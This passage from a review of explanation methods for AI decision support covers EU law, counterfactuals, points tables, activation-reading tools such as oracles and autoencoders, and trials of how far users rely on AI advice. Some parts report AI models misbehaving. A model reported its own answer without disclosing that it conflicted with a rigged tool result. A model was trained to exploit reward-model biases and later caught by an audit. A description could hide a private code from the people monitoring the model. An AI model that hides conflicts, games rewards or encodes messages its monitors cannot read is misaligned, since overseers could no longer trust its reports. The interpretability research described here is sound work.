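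The ban on manipulation in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The law firm Heuking (2026) reports that the amendments kept the category of prohibited practices and added to it. As adopted in 2024, the article bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or the effect of the technique, so a provider could break it without intending the harm. But the word "purposefully" makes it uncertain whether the ban would cover a model that became misleading because its developers trained it on approval. The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Practice Fusion's alerts would probably have fallen outside the ban.

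Most of these explanations go to the person affected by a decision. In the Practice Fusion case, however, the alerts misled doctors, and a loan officer is in the same position. Only Article 13 is meant for the organisations whose staff use a system, to help them interpret its output. A developer could fully meet that requirement without revealing who had paid to influence the advice.

### Changing a decision and contesting it

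The EU court wants explanations to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the common methods are mostly suited to helping people get a different decision next time. Their argument starts from the lender's own standards. Suppose a bank wants to refuse anyone whose chance of default is above a threshold t. If x stands for an applicant's true details, and p(x) for the true probability that a person with those details will default, the bank should refuse her when

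p(x) > t

What the bank does is refuse her when

p̂(x̃) > t

Here p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability, and x̃ is the details in the bank's file. If the two rules give different results, the bank has made a mistake by its own standards and should reverse the decision.

A counterfactual explanation cannot establish that a refusal was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns 1,190 euros a month and tells her that it would have approved her at 1,200. She objects that the two cases deserve the same decision because ten euros doesn't change anyone's reliability. If she is right, the bank is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving at 1,200, in which case the bank should refuse both. She has shown only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, as most models do.

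LIME gives even weaker grounds. It might show that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. If larger loans are never safer, and if LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong. But the error might not change anyone's decision. An estimate of 0.80 that should have been 0.78 is still well above a threshold of 0.6. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anchors.

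They also assume that the applicant's intuitions are correct, but those intuitions can be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, since only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes may come with irregular self-employment, so earning more does not always make a borrower safer.

The argument doesn't cover ethical objections, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. If a counterfactual shows that the applicant's gender changed the decision, she doesn't need to prove that she would repay the loan. Huang and Grote consider such a counterfactual enough to contest the decision, even if a smaller change, such as one more year in her job, would also have led to approval.

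In other discrimination cases, a counterfactual explanation is not enough to prove the claim. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American who applied for low-skilled service jobs and was at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests to reject candidates. Even if a better test score would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that he scored badly because of his bipolar disorder and that the disorder did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point, but another applicant could receive the same explanation and have no such reports.

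How much an explanation has to prove depends on what the applicant is asking for. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that would overturn the decision, so the two papers are less opposed than they seem. An odd counterfactual may be useful by the first standard, because it gives a reviewer a specific question to look into. However, a right to contest does little for the applicant if the reviewer looks at the same score and file and confirms the refusal.

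### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

A refusal can be wrong by the bank's own standards because the file contains errors, the model estimates badly, or the details it uses leave out something that matters. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a form of evidence for each problem.

Errors in the file are the easiest to deal with. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her record shows too high a debt-to-income ratio, but the figure is out of date. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it mentioned the ratio, and the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough. Showing her the whole record and letting her correct it would be simpler. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her run the model on the corrected figures. If the result changed, the bank could hardly defend the refusal without questioning the model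 it relies on.

To find out whether the model might be wrong about an applicant, the bank can train many others in the same way, varying only choices that nobody has good reason to prefer, such as the random starting weights. Suppose it trains 100 equally accurate models, of which 30 would approve her and 70 would refuse her. Only one of the two decisions can be right given her details, so at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. In general,

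chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(share approving, share refusing)

The 30 percent figure describes the random choice of a model, before anyone knows which decision it will produce, not the chance that her own refusal is wrong. If refusal is the right decision, the 30 mistaken models are all ones that the bank did not use. She has shown that her result depended partly on luck, which is a strong reason to review her case, but she has not shown that she would repay. The bank would also have to draw the models at random and without regard to her data, since otherwise it could pick ones that agree with its decision.

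An applicant may also have evidence that the model did not use, just as a student flagged for cheating by software can produce early drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes, on average, no more mistakes than an ideal model with less. Real models are not ideal, and a model trained without drafts cannot use them, so a person has to decide how much weight to give them.

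Explanations can help people find this kind of evidence. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, which can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. He can learn from this counterfactual explanation which pattern to challenge, but only someone who knows about iron, anaemia and thalassaemia would see how to challenge it.

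Huang and Grote would give people a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge to help them decide which questions to put to the model. This would be expensive. Allowing unlimited questions would also be risky, because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Applicants who understand the model well can adjust their details to suit it, and these applicants are more likely to be already advantaged.

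Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge similar costs for lenders, but reply that if a lender cannot give people the means to contest a decision, it may be wrong to automate it at all. They say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. The ruling in CK's case supports this most clearly for the personal data in the file. The judges did not discuss alternative models. They suggested that it could be enough to explain how different data would change the result, which is close to the kind of explanation Freiesleben and colleagues consider inadequate.

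Both proposals also leave open what happens when someone uses the system's output as advice. Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer makes the decision, the applicant has to know how the officer used the score, since the officer may have misused a good score or corrected a bad one. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to find its mistakes. They do not settle who should provide the evidence or who should mediate if the bank does not want to find them.

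### Requiring a justification

Górski reads the right to an explanation in the Consumer Credit Directive as including a right to a justification, which would change what lenders have to provide. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a lender can comply with the law by supplying them and leave the consumer no better off.

Górski compares the score to an expert witness's report. A Polish judge may rely on such a report but is not bound by it, and cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert decided the matter. Górski thinks that a bank that buys scores from an agency should likewise have to give its own reasons. This would at least prevent the attitude he describes in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials treated families unfairly because the "computer said so".

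COMPAS is a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker kept the method secret, but American courts accepted its use because there was a separate rationale for the decision in question. A defendant can challenge a judge's own reasons on appeal. But if the score influenced the judge, the written reasons may not mention it, and the defendant then cannot contest that influence.

CK's case raises the same problem. The credit agency could have written a reasonable argument for refusing her without revealing that its account of the score was wrong. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Such rules could stop a model from misstating the lender's policy, but they would not make the justification a true account of why the lender refused.

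A justification would protect applicants better if the bank were bound by it. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant because her debts exceed 45 percent of her income, and she shows that the true figure is 41 percent. If the bank must then decide again without that reason, the explanation has helped her even if her debt ratio did not drive the score. But if the bank can reply that the model gave her 0.8 anyway, she still has no loan despite disproving the stated reason. To prevent this, Górski's proposal would need a rule for lenders like the one that holds American government agencies to their original reasons.

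## Tests of readable models and of explanations taken from a model's internals

A lender that must defend its stated reasons can do so most easily if those reasons are the whole calculation. Some models are simple enough for users to read the calculation directly, so they need no separate explanation. Language models are far too large for this, so researchers are trying to translate their activations into words.

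### Models simple enough to read

Suppose a bank adds up points for each applicant and recommends refusal at 5 or more:

| Entry in the file | Points |
|---|---|
| Each default in the past two years | +3 |
| Income below 1,000 euros a month | +2 |
| At least two years in the same job | −2 |
| Savings worth three months' income | −2 |

An applicant with two recent defaults, an income of 900 euros a month, a stable job and no savings gets 6 points, so the system recommends refusal. She can see from the scoring table that she would have had 3 points with one fewer default, or 4 with a higher income, and that either score would have been low enough to avoid refusal. The bank can't hide an inconvenient counterfactual, because she can work them all out herself. But the bank could still have tried many tables and kept the one that suited it best.

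The loan officer can also see what the model leaves out. If both defaults happened during a long hospital stay, he can see that the table has no entry for illness and decide whether to follow the recommendation. With a model that takes 200 inputs, he would not know whether the score already reflected the illness. But the table does not show whether three points is the right weight for a default, and he needs the bank's repayment records to check that.

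In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises Rudin's objections that post-hoc explanations are unstable, are often unfaithful to the model, and offer no formal guarantee of accountability. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She held that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income and past defaults. A bank can check this for its own applicants by testing both kinds of model on past loans kept out of their training data.

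A small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if a readable model helps the officer catch more mistakes. Suppose the opaque model is right about 82 applications in 100 and the points table about 80, and the officer accepts 95 percent of right recommendations from either. That gives him about 78 correct decisions with the opaque model and 76 with the table. If he also corrects 4 of the opaque model's 18 mistakes, then to do equally well with the table he has to correct 6 of its 20. We can't assume that he will, since the clinicians who could see that a biased model was relying on the wrong part of an X-ray mostly failed to use that information.

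Rudin's advice is harder to follow when the system has to read letters or medical notes. Leonelli objects that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree, and proposes combining a language model with a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts connected by stated probabilities. The language model would read the documents and fill in a fixed set of facts, such as a benefit claimant's income and employment status. The network would then compute the conclusion from those facts. Experts would write the network in advance, so a claimant could challenge a particular connection in it. Leonelli describes the design without testing it, and calls the translation from text to facts its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network's steps can still be inspected, but its conclusion will be based on the wrong income.

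### Turning activations into words

When advice comes from the language model itself, the reasons it writes can leave out what drove the answer, so researchers have looked for reasons in its activations. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and each layer updates the list using the lists for earlier words. Researchers can record these lists, the activations, at any word and any layer.

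The simplest way to read a middle layer's list of numbers is the logit lens, which treats the list as if it came from the last layer and shows which words the model would be most likely to write next. This produces only single words, so to get sentences, researchers insert the list into a language model's prompt, where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, and have that model describe it. Models do this poorly without training. The main methods differ in what they treat as a right answer during training, which determines what their explanations are good for.

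### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to give explanations that the researchers could check by experiment. They left the target model unchanged and trained a copy of it, the explainer, on three kinds of question.

| Question about the target model | Source of the right answer |
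|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this pattern? | A public catalogue of descriptions |
| Would the output change if some activations came from another sentence? | Swapping the activations and recording the output |
| Would the answer change without this hint? | Removing the hint and asking again |

For the question about swapping, the target model might complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether it now answers "Italy". The explainer has to predict the result. For the question about hints, they add a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without it. Training adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce

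loss = −log P(right answer | question)

averaged over all the questions. The loss is 0.69 when the explainer gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent, and 0.11 at 90 percent.

With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the target, Li and colleagues counted how often each explainer predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be:

| Explainer | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
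|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers had chosen the hint cases so that about half would change, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of them.

For the descriptions of patterns, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated how closely each description matched the catalogue, on a scale from 0 to 100. The trained copy averaged 76.2, compared with 58.5 for looking up the most similar pattern in the training data and 40.1 for the untrained model. The catalogue is imperfect, however. When Li and colleagues tested how well descriptions predicted which words would activate a pattern, the explainer's descriptions did slightly better than the catalogue's.

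The hint results are the most relevant to decision support. A bank could train an explainer to predict whether an assistant would still recommend refusal without the branch manager's note, but a bank that already suspects the note can delete it and run the assistant again. Li and colleagues obtained their correct answers in the same way. An explainer would be more useful for influences that nobody has thought to test. Li and colleagues trained and tested theirs on hints of the same form, so the results don't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar influence.

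In a bank, where fewer notes change the answer, a larger share of the explainer's warnings would also be false. Suppose it classifies 87 percent of cases correctly, roughly in line with its results on hints, and a note changes the recommendation in 20 files out of 100. The explainer would flag about 17 of those 20 files and 10 of the other 80, so more than a third of its warnings would be false. If it did not flag a file, the chance that the note had changed the recommendation would fall from 20 percent to about 4. Li and colleagues say that users must always check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

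### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Li and colleagues suggest that the trained copy did well because a model has "privileged access" to its own internals. But in their results for the descriptions of patterns, two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier version and one trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1, at least as high as the model's own copy. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored only 63.9, though this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that an explainer does better when its activations are more similar to the target's. If so, a model explains itself well largely because of this similarity, which its close relatives share.

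*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) provides further evidence that the explainer need not be the model being explained. The researchers trained small adapters that convert one model's activations into a form another can read. When Qwen3-4B read activations from a Llama model twice its size, it scored 0.402 on recovering facts from the text, compared with 0.421 for Llama itself, and the two were about level on classifying and summarising. But these tests covered only what the text contained. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the unrelated model did much worse on the harder question of whether a hint had changed the answer. That experiment did not include a closely related model, so it cannot show whether the gap came from self-knowledge or from similarity between the explainer and the model being explained.

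Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to credit models with introspection. They count a model as introspecting only if the answer cannot be worked out from the input alone and the model represents something about its internal state, not just uses it. For example, a model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody takes this as evidence that it inspects them.

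Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that other researchers had computed from the models' own activations on sentences about everyday conduct. Simple classifiers given only the numbers for the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted one set of labels at least as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues broke the connection between another set of labels and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

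Another kind of experiment passes this first test. Researchers add the numbers that represent a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects a change, and some models report one. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Two of the models that had passed the original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported tampering with their activations in these trials. When they could choose between tampering and a manipulated prompt, they did not reliably tell the two apart, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

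Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are incapable of it. They also tested models without special training, so their results do not contradict Li and colleagues' figures. A loan officer needs a prediction to be right, whatever process produces it, but the process affects how far he can rely on it in new cases. For example, a trained copy might predict the effect of removing a hint by answering the question without the hint. That method would not work for a habit acquired in training, such as marking down applications sent at three in the morning, because the copy has the same habit.

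### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about a target's activations. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder, and the software adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

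The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so the formula scales v to the same length as h before adding it.

The training data contain about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about instructions the target received, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, or predicts up to 20 pieces of text before or after the recorded activations. Researchers know the right answers because they have the original text.

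Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on information that was not in the text. In one test, they used models that other researchers had trained to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, they trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracles for details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time.

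These oracles were copies of the models made before the models learned the secrets, so their own weights couldn't have contained the answers. This is good evidence that they got information from the activations. An answer that is right 14 or even 35 percent of the time may give an investigator a lead, but a doctor could not act on it. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrongly and, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, tend to answer even when their confidence is low.

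A right answer is also weaker evidence that an oracle has read the model's internals if the text already contained that answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. For example, an oracle asked whether the manager's note influenced a recommendation might recover the note's words and answer yes because such notes often influence recommendations.

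### Describing activations without a question

The question itself can also mislead an oracle. When Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles of their own, simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, reading activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented a reason to do with memorable brand names. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, involves no question:

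1. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives one activation and writes a short description.
2. A reconstructor, which starts as a shortened copy, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reproduction is close to the original, and trains the reconstructor to get closer.

They measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

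where both errors are average squared distances. The researchers first trained the two models on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the measure to between 0.3 and 0.4. The full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, the descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved.

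The best evidence for the method comes from cases where the researchers confirmed a description by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

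In another case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes through the network supported this. A bank would want to know if its loan assistant similarly ignored the result of a credit check.

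The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, and longer training did not make these less common. General themes are more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a source that the passage never mentioned. Unreliable details are a serious weakness for loan decisions, where the number of defaults can decide the case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

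A verbaliser may also draw on its own knowledge. In one test, researchers used invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models to train a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit those biases. Software agents investigated the model, and those with an autoencoder could identify the cause of its behaviour without seeing the training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned from the same documents. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but more to a loan officer, because a verbaliser that associates refusals with defaults might mention defaults whether or not they led to this recommendation.

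### Whether readers can tell a true account from a false one

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves, by changing what words mean, that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "debt" for income and "income" for debt, and the reconstructor switches the words back before reconstructing. The reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but the description misleads a loan officer who reads it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also criticises using reconstruction as the criterion for an explanation.

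Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a private code in their own autoencoders. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions. Denamganaï tested two released autoencoders by comparing the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser to an outside reconstructor. For Gemma-3-12B, the one trained with the verbaliser made better reconstructions from the verbaliser's descriptions in some tests, which points to a private code. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did not.

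Denamganaï also measured directly how much the descriptions help a reader. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed in one or two claims. Another language model then judged which account was true. Its score is

gain = (result with the evidence − result with shuffled evidence) / (perfect result − result with shuffled evidence)

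For example, if the judge picks the true account 25 percent of the time with evidence from the wrong conversations and 34 percent with the right evidence, the gain is 9 of a possible 75 points, or 12 percent.

Descriptions from an autoencoder gave a gain of 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 percent from the conversation itself. A private code does not explain this gap, since the gain was lower for Qwen, whose autoencoder showed no sign of one. An Activation Oracle's answers gave 19 percent and the logit lens at most 7. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account belonged to. In a bank, they might show that the assistant was processing a loan application with arrears, but not whether it had registered one default or two.

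The officer has the file and can count the defaults himself. He needs an explanation for what he cannot learn from the file, such as whether the manager's note changed the recommendation. Denamganaï also tested this, using hints in multiple-choice questions. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them learned little about whether it had caused the answer.

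Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had similar difficulty with hints. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. A language model used the descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused the mistake. Its judgements stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and the researchers' changes to the method did not help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and they cite a study in which several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting the effect of editing a prompt. Denamganaï's classifier points to a different problem, at least in the two models he tested, because the information was in the activations but did not reach the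 text.

Other results from Bazzani and Mossing are more encouraging. Qwen3-8B identified when a book was written, or a writer's age group or native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. So the descriptions revealed information that the model had but could not report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so using a stronger model to read the text might be more useful than an explanation.

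Researchers are also trying to reduce the false claims. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbaliser for true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that could fit a description instead of a single one, and this slowed the growth of false claims in three families of models. But both teams judge claims by whether the surrounding text supports them, which does not test claims about why the model gave its answer.

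### What a loan officer or doctor would still need

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review research on the internal workings of models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's internals, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

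A doctor deciding about one patient would need to know how likely the explanation in that case is to be right, but the published results are mostly averages over exam questions, invented facts and short texts. Developers could more usefully measure how often removing an input changes the recommendation when the explanation names that input as the cause. They would have to measure this separately for different kinds of case and report it with each explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that their measurements cannot serve as probabilities. If 20 percent of transcripts show signs that a model suspects it is being tested, this does not mean that the model suspects so 20 percent of the time.

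Access is another obstacle, because all these methods need the model's activations or a trained copy of the model, and a bank that rents a language model over the internet usually receives only text. The provider would have to produce the explanations and would choose how to train the explainer. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers has more control. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end processor, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released autoencoders for several open models. Using an autoencoder takes a lot of computation, however, because it generates about 500 pieces of text for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to cover every word of a transcript longer than about 10,000 words.

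The largest gap in this evidence is that the readers in these experiments were mostly language models, simple classifiers and the researchers themselves, not people deciding whether to follow advice. Li and colleagues warn that more faithful self-reports could lead users to overestimate how trustworthy a model is. An account that seems to reveal a model's actual reasoning might be especially persuasive, even when it is false.

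A hospital or bank could test whether explanations help by giving staff the same right and wrong recommendations with no explanation, with the model's own stated reasons, or with a description of its activations, and comparing how often they catch the wrong ones. Without such a test, methods that describe activations are better suited to developers and auditors, who can treat a description as a lead and check it by experiment, as the team that found the faulty Russian training data did. For a loan decision that depends on a few entries in a table, a points system that the loan officer can check by hand would be better, provided it is about as accurate on the bank's own records.

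## Trials of ways to make an answer checkable

A loan officer who can tell that a recommendation is wrong can reject it without knowing how the assistant reached it. Researchers have tried to help people spot wrong answers by changing what appears beside an answer, when people see it, and how developers train the model to write it. Most of their trials assume that neither the provider nor the system is trying to mislead anyone.

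### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared five ways of presenting an answer, with 25 people in each group. Participants had finished high school, and each judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from the model DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight were correct. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, so that they would have to depend on the explanation.

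One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
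| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

By this measure, showing the answer alone did worst. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong ones, compared with 74 right and 58 wrong ones for people given one-sided explanations. People given these explanations would accept four more wrong answers, but wrong answers would make up a smaller share of all the answers they accepted.

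Palod and colleagues describe two-sided explanations as the only format that beat the answer alone on both right and wrong answers, but their table shows that summaries did too. The groups are also too small to support a firm conclusion. Each judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2 and 46.9 percent is seven judgements. Rough 95 percent confidence intervals for the benefit of two-sided explanations run from −7 to 21 percentage points over the answer alone and from −3 to 25 over one-sided explanations. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made several of the judgements. Earlier results are mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no gain from adding the case for a second answer, but the ChatGPT-5 comments that helped students in Cohen and colleagues' study covered every option.

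Participants found one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 percent of cases, the highest rate, compared with 56.5 percent for reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those explanations afterwards, with instructions to argue that the answer was correct.

DeepSeek V3 also had to produce objections even when there was nothing to object to. For one correct answer, it listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, but found none in the solution. A careful reader can notice that such an objection would fit almost any answer. A supplier that wanted its advice accepted could make every objection this weak, and the loan officer would believe he had heard both sides. The opposing case would be more useful if it came from someone with no interest in the sale.

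### Sources and contradictions

An officer who cannot judge an argument may still be able to look up the facts in it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no style factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question came with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time.

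| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, which is what a bank would want. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

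Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the answer shown was wrong, participants were right 37.0 percent of the time if they opened a link and 24.2 percent if they did not. Even after opening a link, they accepted the wrong answer in most cases. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people. Participants also spent about twice as long on questions where they clicked.

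Kim and colleagues noticed that three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3 percent when it did not. But the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and the three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

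Links and contradictions help users check an answer only if the provider is honest. All the links in the experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, and Kim and colleagues warn that junk links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible just by being there. A dishonest provider could also cite real pages that leave out inconvenient facts. Contradictions are a useful warning only while they are accidental. Wen and colleagues' reading model, trained on human approval, already produced consistent but untrue arguments for wrong answers.

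### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested cheaper changes with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was often wrong by design, and answered again. One group saw the ordinary advice, and each of the others saw one of three altered versions:

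- a disclaimer, identical on right and wrong advice, reminding people to verify the information
- red highlighting on words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability as it wrote them
- an argument that implied an answer without stating it

These are the results for the logic questions when the advice contradicted a person's first answer:

| Version | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
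|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people reject wrong advice significantly more often. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, but these declines were not significant. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62.

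A disclaimer did best, which is odd because the same sentence appeared on every piece of advice and so could not show which advice was wrong. It may have prompted people to check. But the result comes from two logic questions, and in the jar task no version significantly improved the ratio. Rejecting wrong advice is also a lower standard than error recovery, and none of the versions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

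The changes also had drawbacks. All three made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. In the jar task, people who had to work out the implied number spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first answer, as those who saw the number stated.

A dishonest provider would lose little by adding a disclaimer, and might use it to blame the officer afterwards. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning they see every day. Highlighting would not hinder a dishonest provider much either. It marks words the model generated with low confidence, and a model trained to argue for a product could recommend it with high confidence.

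### Deciding before seeing the advice

All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered on their own first, which may itself have made them less willing to follow the advice. Researchers call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing". In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

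Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs and had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results of the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
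| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

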